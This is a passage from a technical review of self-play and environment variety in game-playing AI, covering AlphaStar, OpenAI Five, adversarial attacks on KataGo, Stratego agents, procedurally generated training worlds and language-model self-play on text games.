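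The last 17 days of training may have added less than the table suggests, because the middle version may have been better than its placing. Vinyals and colleagues say its rating was "still increasing" when they stopped the test. The agent was frozen and no longer learning, but its account had started without a rating and was still climbing as it won.

DeepMind told Scientific American that it had completed the StarCraft challenge. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, told BBC News that the lab "may rest at this point" and not pursue the very best players. The online critic took this to mean that DeepMind had realized it needed another breakthrough and was presenting a partial success as a victory. After the games against Serral, he withdrew that interpretation but stood by the rest of his argument.

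Silver's remark is poor evidence either way. A lab can stop because its agents have stopped improving, because further improvement costs too much, or because it would rather work on something else. Joshua Hayward, then Britain's top player, thought AlphaStar only needed more time to come up with its own innovations, and told BBC News that it would be disappointing if the project ended there. Silver did say that nobody knew how to build an "AlphaStar Zero" that could explore the game without human examples, a problem that more training might not fix.

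### Playing the same opponent again

A ladder rating measures how well an agent plays against people who have mostly never played it before. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

A serious weakness can have little effect on a player's win rate. AlphaStar's final version won 68% of its games. If one ladder opponent in 50 used a trick that beat it every time, its win rate would fall by little more than one percentage point and its rating by about 20 points, far less than the error in a 30-game rating. But somebody who knew the trick could win every game. Researchers later found weaknesses of this sort in Go programs that were much stronger than any human.

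The limited evidence available suggests that people did improve against AlphaStar. MaNa lost five games and won the sixth, although he faced a different agent each time. One spectator said the player who won 7–3 at BlizzCon had largely worked out how to beat AlphaStar by the end, and expected him to win more than 90 of the next hundred games. MaNa also said that, as a professional, he could still spot weaknesses in the ladder version.

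Finding out would take a long series in which a professional plays one frozen agent and has time to study it between games. The nearest thing was probably Wünsch's practice games. He reportedly played many while DeepMind was developing AlphaStar, but the scientific paper doesn't give the results.

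## Other agents trained by self-play in one game

DeepMind stopped training AlphaStar while its ratings were still rising, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off. Researchers did follow-up work on agents for some other games. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 agent from scratch, one academic group used thousands of GPU-days to look for ways to beat a Go program, and another built a much stronger successor to DeepMind's Stratego agent. In each case, the later agent played by the same rules as the earlier one, which helps distinguish a limit set by the game from one set by the training method.

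A single case of one agent beating another under the same rules is enough to show that the rules didn't hold the weaker agent back. But two agents usually differ in many ways, and one comparison doesn't show which difference mattered or whether it would matter in StarCraft. Researchers are also more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, so a few cases can't show how often self-play stalls.

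### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and fog hides much of the map, as in StarCraft. In April 2019 OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), was trained more simply than AlphaStar. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes. They played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and 20% against older versions, with no exploiters and no imitation stage. The team still used human knowledge when it rewarded the agent for intermediate successes, such as collecting resources, and scripted the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI Five is therefore good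 evidence that an agent can reach the top of a complex video game with some human guidance but no human replays.

OpenAI Five also learned a smaller version of Dota 2 than people play. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI left out items that let a player control several units at once. No hero can appear twice in a match, so 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million five-against-five match-ups, while 117 allow about 2 × 10¹⁶. We can't infer from its win over OG in the smaller game how it would have done in the full one.

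A few days after that match, OpenAI let the public play the agent for four days, partly to see whether people could exploit it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned; without those, the figure is 99.0%. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. If every team had had the same chance of winning, about one game in 170, few would have won twice. Some teams were probably much better than the rest or had found a weakness, though they had only four days to look for one.

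#### Carrying an agent through changes to the game

Dota 2 did not stay still during the ten months of training. Its publisher, Valve, released new versions, and OpenAI kept changing the network and the parts of the game it supported. Starting again each time would have cost too much. The team instead used what it called surgery, which converts the old network into one that fits the new inputs and outputs but plays as before. In the simplest case the new policy π̂ has to satisfy

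π̂(*o*) = π(*o*) for every observation *o*.

To add an input, for example, one can connect it to the network with weights of zero, so it has no effect until training changes them. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries and moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against OG.

Afterwards the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, with the final network design and settings. Rerun's training used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five's, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it.

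Berner and colleagues write that the older agent had "plateaued at a weaker skill level". The cause was probably that agent's history, since Rerun had the same game and the same design, which rules out the game and the size of the network. The history included both the surgeries and long periods of training under settings that the team later abandoned, and one rerun can't separate their effects.

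OpenAI Five trained on many versions of Dota 2, while Rerun trained only on the final version and was far better at it. This seems to count against the idea that a changing environment is good for an agent in itself. But the changes were fairly small, nobody chose them for their teaching value, and the match between the two agents measured only skill at the final version, so the comparison is hardly evidence about breadth of skill.

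A single setting could also hold back a trained agent. OpenAI Five discounted later rewards, which gives an effective planning horizon of

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ),

where *T* is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9993 the horizon is about three minutes. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it played better, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

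### Go

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and with enough search it plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The attacker could get the KataGo network's output for any position but could not see its weights. An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo, so the attacker began against early, weak versions and moved on to later ones as it started to win. The main exploiters in AlphaStar's league trained in a similar way.

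The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same attacker.

The researchers therefore repeated the attack on the patched program. The second attacker coaxes KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture. The trick works against the unpatched program too:

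| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but no practical amount removes the weakness. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and at 10 million it takes more than an hour per move.

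The attacker is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs, forming a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games like Go contain fewer such cycles among the strongest players, yet this one includes the strongest program anybody could download. Their spinning-top model may still describe players who are all trying to play well in general, but it poorly predicts how a strong agent will do against an opponent who has studied only that agent.

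If each side plays black and white equally often, an attacker's win rate of 97.3% puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.95 or more, out of 1. As in chess, the effort an attacker needs is more informative than exploitability. The second attacker used about 14% of KataGo's training budget. In parallel work, Timbers and colleagues beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when it did not search and in 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

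People can learn the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness isn't limited to one training run.

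#### Why self-play left the gap

The rules of Go allow ring-shaped groups, so one could have appeared in any of KataGo's training games. Two copies of KataGo presumably seldom played into the dangerous positions, and the network got little practice at judging them. Idealized self-play would correct every such weakness, but real self-play mostly corrects mistakes that the current opponent can exploit, and KataGo's opponent misjudged the same positions.

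The attempt to repair KataGo partly supports this explanation. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that examined 32 positions per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as it had already trained. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when the network examined 100,000. The attacker still used rings, in a slightly different way.

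Practice had therefore taught KataGo to handle the attacks it met, but not to judge rings in general. The researchers think that much more practice might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. The design of the network may matter too. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study of Nim, a children's matchstick game with a known optimal strategy. The study concluded that learning patterns is not enough and that more abstract representations might help. Nim is not difficult, so an agent that plays it badly has a problem with how it learns.

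Wang, Gleave and colleagues suggest that training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, might produce more robust agents than plain self-play, though it would take more compute. That is plausible, but AlphaStar's exploiters had relatively little training in which to find weaknesses. A main exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps between restarts, about 2% of what a main agent received over 44 days, whereas the attacker that discovered the ring trick used 14% as much compute as its target. The exploiters had a head start from imitation, but they could still easily have missed a weakness as serious as KataGo's.

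### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, but until then each player has to guess the identity of the opponent's pieces. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

DeepMind's agent DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play. In 2022 it ranked third among all players since 2002 on the website Gravon, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego*. Karl Tuyls of DeepMind said the work showed that Stratego "does not require search techniques to solve it", but DeepNash had not solved the game. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

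That record comes from a rival team, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They also argue that the best players had left Gravon by 2022. Their agent, Ataraxos, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer over 20 games, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
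| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Searches before each move | No | Yes |
| Against Niemeijer | Lost | Won 15, lost 1, drew 4 |

Nobody reported a series like this for AlphaStar. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games, and earned extra money for every win or draw. The result is much better evidence than a ladder rating that Ataraxos has no easily found weakness. It could still have a well-hidden one, as KataGo did. Professionals had used KataGo for about three years before a program found the ring trick.

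#### How Ataraxos avoided the plateau

Ataraxos's designers used two penalties to keep self-play from going round in circles. In simplified form, each update looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σₐ π(*a*) A(*a*) − α KL(π ‖ ρ) − β KL(π ‖ π_old).

A(*a*) estimates how much better move *a* is than the policy's average, ρ is a policy that moves at random, π_old is the policy before the update, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The α penalty keeps the agent from becoming predictable too soon, and the β penalty keeps each step small. Training starts with large steps and a strong pull towards random play, then gradually reduces both.

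Sokota and colleagues found that if they weakened the pull towards randomness too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, then lost its variety and with it most of its capacity to learn, and was often easy to exploit. If they weakened it too slowly, the agent stayed weak. They also found that lowering the learning rate on a schedule was crucial to avoid a plateau late in training. The game and the network were the same with and without the schedule, so this is about the cleanest evidence available of a plateau caused by the method.

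AlphaStar had a penalty of the same general kind, but it pulled the agent towards human play. A pull towards random play was enough for Ataraxos, so human data isn't the only thing that can stop an agent from abandoning its options too early. A random pull might well fail in StarCraft, though, because random orders there almost never produce a working army, while random moves in Stratego still lead to battles and captured pieces.

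Ataraxos also searches ahead. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), quoting a report in Ars Technica, presents this search as the bigger innovation. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos plays out each candidate move under many such predictions, then applies one more update of the same form to the current decision. Suppose the policy chooses between two moves and plays one of them 10% of the time, but the search rates that move 0.05 higher than the other. With the values used in the match, α = 0.002 and β = 0.02, the update raises that move's probability to 57%.

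In the team's tests, search added about 120 Elo points, enough to win roughly two games in three against the same network without search. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, the network won 50-game series without search against three of the four top-ranked players, though only by 26 to 21 against Niemeijer.

The rules of Stratego had not changed since 2022, so they can't have kept DeepNash below the best humans. It is less clear which part of DeepNash's method held it back, because Ataraxos had a different learning rule and network and also used search. A direct match might have helped, but DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that DeepNash's code no longer works. Ataraxos probably hasn't reached the limit of the game either, as its designers list changes to the network and search that they expect would make it stronger.

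The same techniques matched or beat the best earlier results in Barrage Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. But each game had its own separately trained networks, as with DeepMind's AlphaZero.

### StarCraft: Brood War

Vinyals and colleagues called the discovery of new StarCraft strategies "intractable with naive self-play exploration methods", and the agent they trained without human data finished far below the game's "very easy" bot. Pluto, a 2026 project for StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original StarCraft, could eventually test that view. The project's page, *Pluto*, describes a single neural network, trained by self-play reinforcement learning, that plays all three races with no scripted play.

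The developers do not state whether training began from random weights or from human games, and they give no ratings, win rates or tournament results. They have released the program as a beta for testing, without its training code. If the network started from random weights and beat strong opponents, it would be excellent evidence that learning StarCraft doesn't require human data.

Pluto also picks its opening from a list of named builds and favours those that have worked against the same opponent before. It can therefore adapt between games, which AlphaStar and Ataraxos could not. But if people wrote the list, Pluto uses human knowledge much as AlphaStar did with its sampled build orders. For now, Pluto gives no reason to change one's view of human data in either direction.

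Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game in which players move armies around a grid, offers better-documented evidence. One early learning agent began by imitating people because, as its developer explains in *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, an agent that moves at random on a full-size board almost never captures the enemy general, so it rarely gets a win to learn from. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka and Schmid, describes a later agent trained without imitation or a population of opponents. With modest computing resources, it reached first place on a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players.

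Human data had seemed like the practical starting point for that game until a better training setup made it unnecessary. The same could happen in StarCraft, but winning there requires a much longer chain of correct decisions, from gathering minerals to controlling an army.

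## Experiments that vary the training environment

The agents for Dota 2, Go and Stratego played only the games they had trained on, so their results show skill at those games. To study breadth, researchers change how varied an agent's training environments are, then test it in held-out environments, which it has never encountered.

A good result is stronger evidence of broad ability when the test environments are less familiar to the agent. An agent that has practised in a thousand mazes and solves a new one has learned something about mazes in general, but it may not be able to do anything else.

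### New levels of the same game

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates. For each game, the program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same program.

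Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so agents with 100 levels averaged about 2 million steps per level, and agents with 100,000 levels averaged about 2,000. Agents with more levels saw more variety without training for longer, so the comparison isolates the effect of variety well.

In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the agents' scores on the training levels, even though there were more of them to learn. Cobbe and colleagues think a varied set of levels works as a curriculum.

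They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, sending an agent back to the first level whenever it failed. Most agents became competent at the early levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

SCC, a StarCraft agent, practised on one map and still beat the built-in bot on others. This seems to be a counterexample, but SCC's imitation data covered more than one map. It then faced many different opponents, so its games would have varied far more than repeated attempts at the same Procgen level.

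The main limitation of the Procgen experiments is that the training and test levels came from the same program. Each agent also learned only one of the 16 games. The results are strong evidence that variety within a game helps an agent with new levels of that game, but they don't show whether it helps with a different game.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether self-play in one game teaches skills useful elsewhere. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

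At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in over the top. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area.

The researchers expected progress to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because an agent holding a box could push itself along even while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

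This autocurriculum produced six stages of strategy, although the agents weren't rewarded for using boxes or ramps. Fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the rooms and objects less from game to game, so competition alone wasn't enough to produce all six.

The researchers then gave the agents five new tasks with the same bodies, senses and kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with "exploring" agents that had earned rewards for reaching situations they had rarely been in.

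| New task | Agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

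The shelter result is the most surprising, because the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that their agents reused what they had learned about interpreting a scene but could not reuse whole skills, because those were too closely tied to hide-and-seek. As training went on, the agents got better at the two tasks that required finding their way and remembering places. Their performance at moving objects into position did not follow their progress in hide-and-seek.

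This is fairly good evidence for a limit on breadth, since the agents transferred little even to tasks with familiar objects. The main confound is the transfer method. For most tasks, the researchers reset the network's final layer and retrained the agents, and a better way of reusing skills might have revealed more of what they had learned.

### Letting a teacher choose the levels

A program can generate more levels than an agent could ever play, and many of them will be trivial or impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed an approach in which a "teacher" chooses levels for a "student". In unsupervised environment design, the teacher looks for levels where the student's regret is high, meaning that the student does much worse than it could:

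Regret(π, *m*) = [max over π′ of V(π′, *m*)] − V(π, *m*).

Here V(π, *m*) is the average reward that policy π earns on level *m*. For example, suppose the teacher can choose between two mazes:

| Maze | Best possible reward | Student's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The goal is around two corners | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A teacher that maximizes regret chooses the maze with the reachable goal. Once the student earns 0.9 there, its regret is zero and the teacher has to find a different maze. A teacher that only minimized the student's reward would choose the sealed goal, which teaches nothing because nobody can reach it.

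If the teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The student can then solve every solvable level, provided that some single policy can. The guarantee covers only levels the teacher can build, and training may never reach the equilibrium.

The best possible reward is usually unknown, so researchers must estimate regret. PAIRED, the method introduced in the 2020 paper, trains a second student and rewards the teacher for the difference between the two students' scores. The teacher gets no reward for sealing off the goal, because both students then score zero. In unfamiliar environments, PAIRED's students did better than students trained on random levels or by a teacher rewarded for lowering their scores.

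Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates levels at random, so it has no teacher to train. It saves the levels where the student's rewards most exceeded the predictions of the student's value function, a sign that the student could still improve there. The student then practises on the saved levels. PLR resembles AlphaStar's prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), but it prioritizes levels instead of opponents.

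*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that also makes small random edits to the saved levels, such as removing a wall. It starts with empty rooms and gradually turns them into complicated mazes. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of test mazes measuring 51 × 51 tiles, roughly ten times the size of the training mazes. PLR's agents solved 25%, and agents trained by the other methods failed.

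ACCEL's agents learned to roughly follow the wall on their left, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. Training on enough different mazes apparently made a general rule more useful than memorizing routes, although the skill is still limited to mazes.

These experiments mainly compare ways of choosing levels, so the results depend partly on how well each method was working. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reported that PAIRED could perform about as well as the replay methods after several changes, including bonuses for more varied choices by the teacher and students. Part of PAIRED's earlier disadvantage therefore came from the difficulty of training its teacher.

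Agents trained for a wide range of environments can also be less skilled at hard ones. An earlier method, POET, creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a specialist for each. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried their general agents on six of POET's hardest courses. The success rates were low, though nine of ten training runs produced an agent that solved at least one course in 100 attempts. The test was somewhat unfair to the general agents, because they faced a new version of the course every time, while each POET specialist had solved one fixed version. Still, Parker-Holder and colleagues expect that specialists may solve courses that a general agent can't, but will do badly on others.

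### Generated games

Mazes and obstacle courses vary the setting but keep much the same goal. XLand, a simulated 3D environment, varies the goal too. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a game, a world to play it in and the other players. One game might reward an agent for standing near a purple cube, and another for seeing its opponent without being seen. The agent receives a description of its goal along with its view of the world.

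According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. During training, the system kept generating tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent. The researchers tested the agents on separate tasks, including hand-made versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

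The agents earned some reward on every generated test task except a few that people couldn't do either. This standard is easy to meet, since reward on a single step was enough. The agents often seemed to try things until something worked, and then stopped. More impressively, with 30 minutes of extra training they could adapt to complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all.

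This is real transfer, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the variety of tasks. DeepMind also used a special network design, adjusted the training settings automatically and had each generation of agents learn from the one before. Isolating the effect of variety would require training the same agent for equally long on a single XLand game and giving it the same tests.

#### Adapting within a few attempts

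DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, made a better comparison possible. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version of XLand in which the rules of the world also change from task to task. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent may not be told this rule, in which case it has to discover it by experimenting.

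AdA gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its weights stay fixed, but it remembers earlier attempts, so it can spend the first finding out which objects combine and use that knowledge in the next. AdA's scores improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks.

The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved at about the same rate across attempts. Some people experienced lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is more informative than who scored higher.

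The most direct test of variety compared versions of AdA trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with versions trained on a pool of 25 billion. Those trained on the larger pool did better on held-out tasks, particularly the tasks where AdA's scores were lowest. The larger of two networks benefited more. The network and the training method were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that greater variety caused the improvement. The researchers trained each version only once, but they had found little difference between repeated runs.

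Agents that received tasks at random did much worse than those that received tasks suited to their current ability. A standard recurrent network, which has a simpler form of memory, did not learn to adapt even with the same tasks. An agent can therefore remain narrow because of how it learns, even in a varied environment.

AdA's new abilities plateaued after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on both the size of its network and the range of its tasks, and they expect that ten times the computing power would exhaust what AdA could learn. AdA improved with either a larger network or a larger pool of tasks, which supports their explanation but doesn't show which limit matters more.

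### Random physics problems

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *Kinetix* to get a wider variety of tasks than XLand's, in which an agent always moves a similar body around a world. Kinetix is a two-dimensional physics simulator that assembles tasks at random from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and its goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Depending on the parts, this might mean driving a car, making a robot walk or playing pinball.

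The researchers trained the agents for 5 billion steps on random tasks, then tested them on 74 levels that people had designed. They trained and tested separately on small, medium and large levels. Without further training, the agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. On the large levels they improved slowly and unevenly, partly because many of the large random levels were probably impossible and the agents learned nothing from them.

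The general agent was also a good starting point for learning particular tasks. In one, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent that practised only this task for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general agent reached it about 5% of the time before practising this task, and reliably after a little more training.

Broad experience gave the general agent the early successes that AlphaStar got from human data. But Matthews and colleagues found such a large benefit on only two of the 74 levels, and on at least one other level the general agent learned more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

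The comparison also leaves out the general agent's 5 billion steps of earlier training. That much extra training might not help a specialist that never succeeds, but it could make a difference on other levels. The agents had not seen the 74 test levels, but Kinetix's random generator could in principle have produced every one of them.

Preliminary experiments with PLR and ACCEL gave no improvement over random levels in Kinetix. A simpler method, which estimates the student's success rate *p* on each level and picks levels where *p*(1 − *p*) is high, worked better. AlphaStar's league used the same formula to find evenly matched opponents. The Kinetix results suggest that regret-based methods that work well for mazes may not work for a more varied set of tasks.

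### Worlds from a generative model

Procgen, XLand and Kinetix generate levels with programs that people wrote. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 instead uses a neural network to generate an interactive world from a text description or an image. As an agent presses keys, the network generates what the agent would see next, so nobody has to program the world's rules.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that learned partly in such worlds. The agent views the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, trained further on recordings of people playing games and then by reinforcement learning. Its ten training environments included No Man's Sky and Valheim.

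The researchers tested SIMA 2 on games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1, which was not built on Gemini. Without game training, the Gemini model that SIMA 2 was made from completed only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger Gemini model completed 7.0%. General knowledge did not make Gemini good at playing, and SIMA 1's experience of many games did not prepare it well for a new one. SIMA 2 benefited from having both, though it also differed from SIMA 1 in other ways.

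Game training also weakened SIMA 2's other skills. It scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, about 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test. The researchers call these losses minor, though they had mixed non-game material into the training to limit them. The losses fit the theoretical concern that training only for games can make a network lose other abilities.

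SIMA 2 could also improve without new human examples. In the Viking survival game ASKA, which was not among its training games, Gemini scored videos of SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. It first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks but eventually reached the passing score on all of them.

The researchers used the same method in Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised tasks in urban worlds, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The researchers then tested it in natural landscapes, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100, and on most of the natural ones.

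This is encouraging but rather weak evidence that generated worlds broaden an agent's skills. Most of the tasks involved getting to a place, a skill that is useful in both cities and forests. Gemini's scores served as both the training reward and the test result, so SIMA 2 may have learned partly to do what Gemini scores highly. Gemini could also recognize a mushroom before SIMA 2 entered Genie 3. The researchers did not compare these results with those from equally long practice in a single world, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than variety.

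### Whether a generator is just a bigger fixed environment

A program that generates levels is still a static environment, like NetHack. AdA's 25 billion tasks were even sampled before training began. One might therefore object that generating levels only postpones when there is nothing new to learn.

The experiments support part of this objection. People could do a hand-made task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA failed at it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped AdA on some tasks but couldn't make up for what its training tasks lacked.

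The walking experiments by Parker-Holder and colleagues give a clearer example. In one, the training courses contained stumps, pits and rough ground, but no stairs. The table shows the share of test courses the agents completed.

| Test course | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 73% |
| Stairs | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's agents did much worse on stairs, the one obstacle their generator could not produce. Stairs might be harder anyway, so the lack of practice may not explain the whole drop. But the agents did climb some stairs, and those in the maze experiments solved mazes far larger than any they had trained on. An agent's abilities can therefore extend somewhat beyond its training environment, even if they weaken quickly.

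Variety doesn't remove the limit on breadth, so the objection is correct on that point. It is a less convincing reason to think variety is unimportant, because AdA handled more held-out tasks when trained on a larger pool, even though the smaller and larger pools were both fixed.

Training may also reach its limit much sooner for breadth than for skill at a game like Go, since AdA began to level off so soon. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can solve every course its settings allow. Those courses vary only the arrangement of obstacles such as stumps and pits, so a walker that has mastered them all has no reason to learn a different skill, such as climbing a ladder.

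Genie 3 might extend the limit much further, because its worlds don't depend on a short list of settings. The SIMA 2 researchers connect it with the goal of a generator that could produce any type of environment. Finding mushrooms and lollipops is a weak test of that. A harder test would be for an agent to learn a game with exact rules, such as chess, inside Genie 3 and then beat opponents on a real board.

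## Self-play in language models

Since 2025, several groups have used self-play to train language models on text-only games and problems. Some of the models got better at mathematics after practising only tic-tac-toe, poker and bargaining. This looks like strong evidence against a limit on how broadly a model can learn from fixed games.

Before any self-play, a language model is pretrained to predict huge amounts of text, including a great deal of mathematics. Self-play might then teach it new skills or only get it to use skills it already has. Either would raise its test scores, so the controls matter more here than the headline results.

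### Two copies play a game

A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. In a text game, it reads a description of the position, then writes some reasoning and a move. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation. One network played both sides, with a prompt specifying which player it was. The winner got +1 and the loser −1, with no reward before the end of the game.

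Training makes everything a player wrote in a won game more likely, including the reasoning, and everything it wrote in a lost game less likely. This is unfair when one side has an advantage. The SPIRAL method therefore keeps a running average *b* of the results for each role in each game, and trains on the difference:

*A* = *R* − *b*, where *b* is updated to α*b* + (1 − α)*R* after each game.

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, and a draw counts slightly against the first player. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

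With the correction, 400 steps of training on the three games raised every model's average score on eight standard tests: six in mathematics, one in science and one covering many subjects. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
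| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains are large for the first three models, and the games contained none of the test problems. The agents that Baker and colleagues trained on hide-and-seek, however, benefited very little from that training, even when the new task was to build a shelter. It would be very surprising if tic-tac-toe were better training than hide-and-seek, so the difference probably comes from what the models had already learned.

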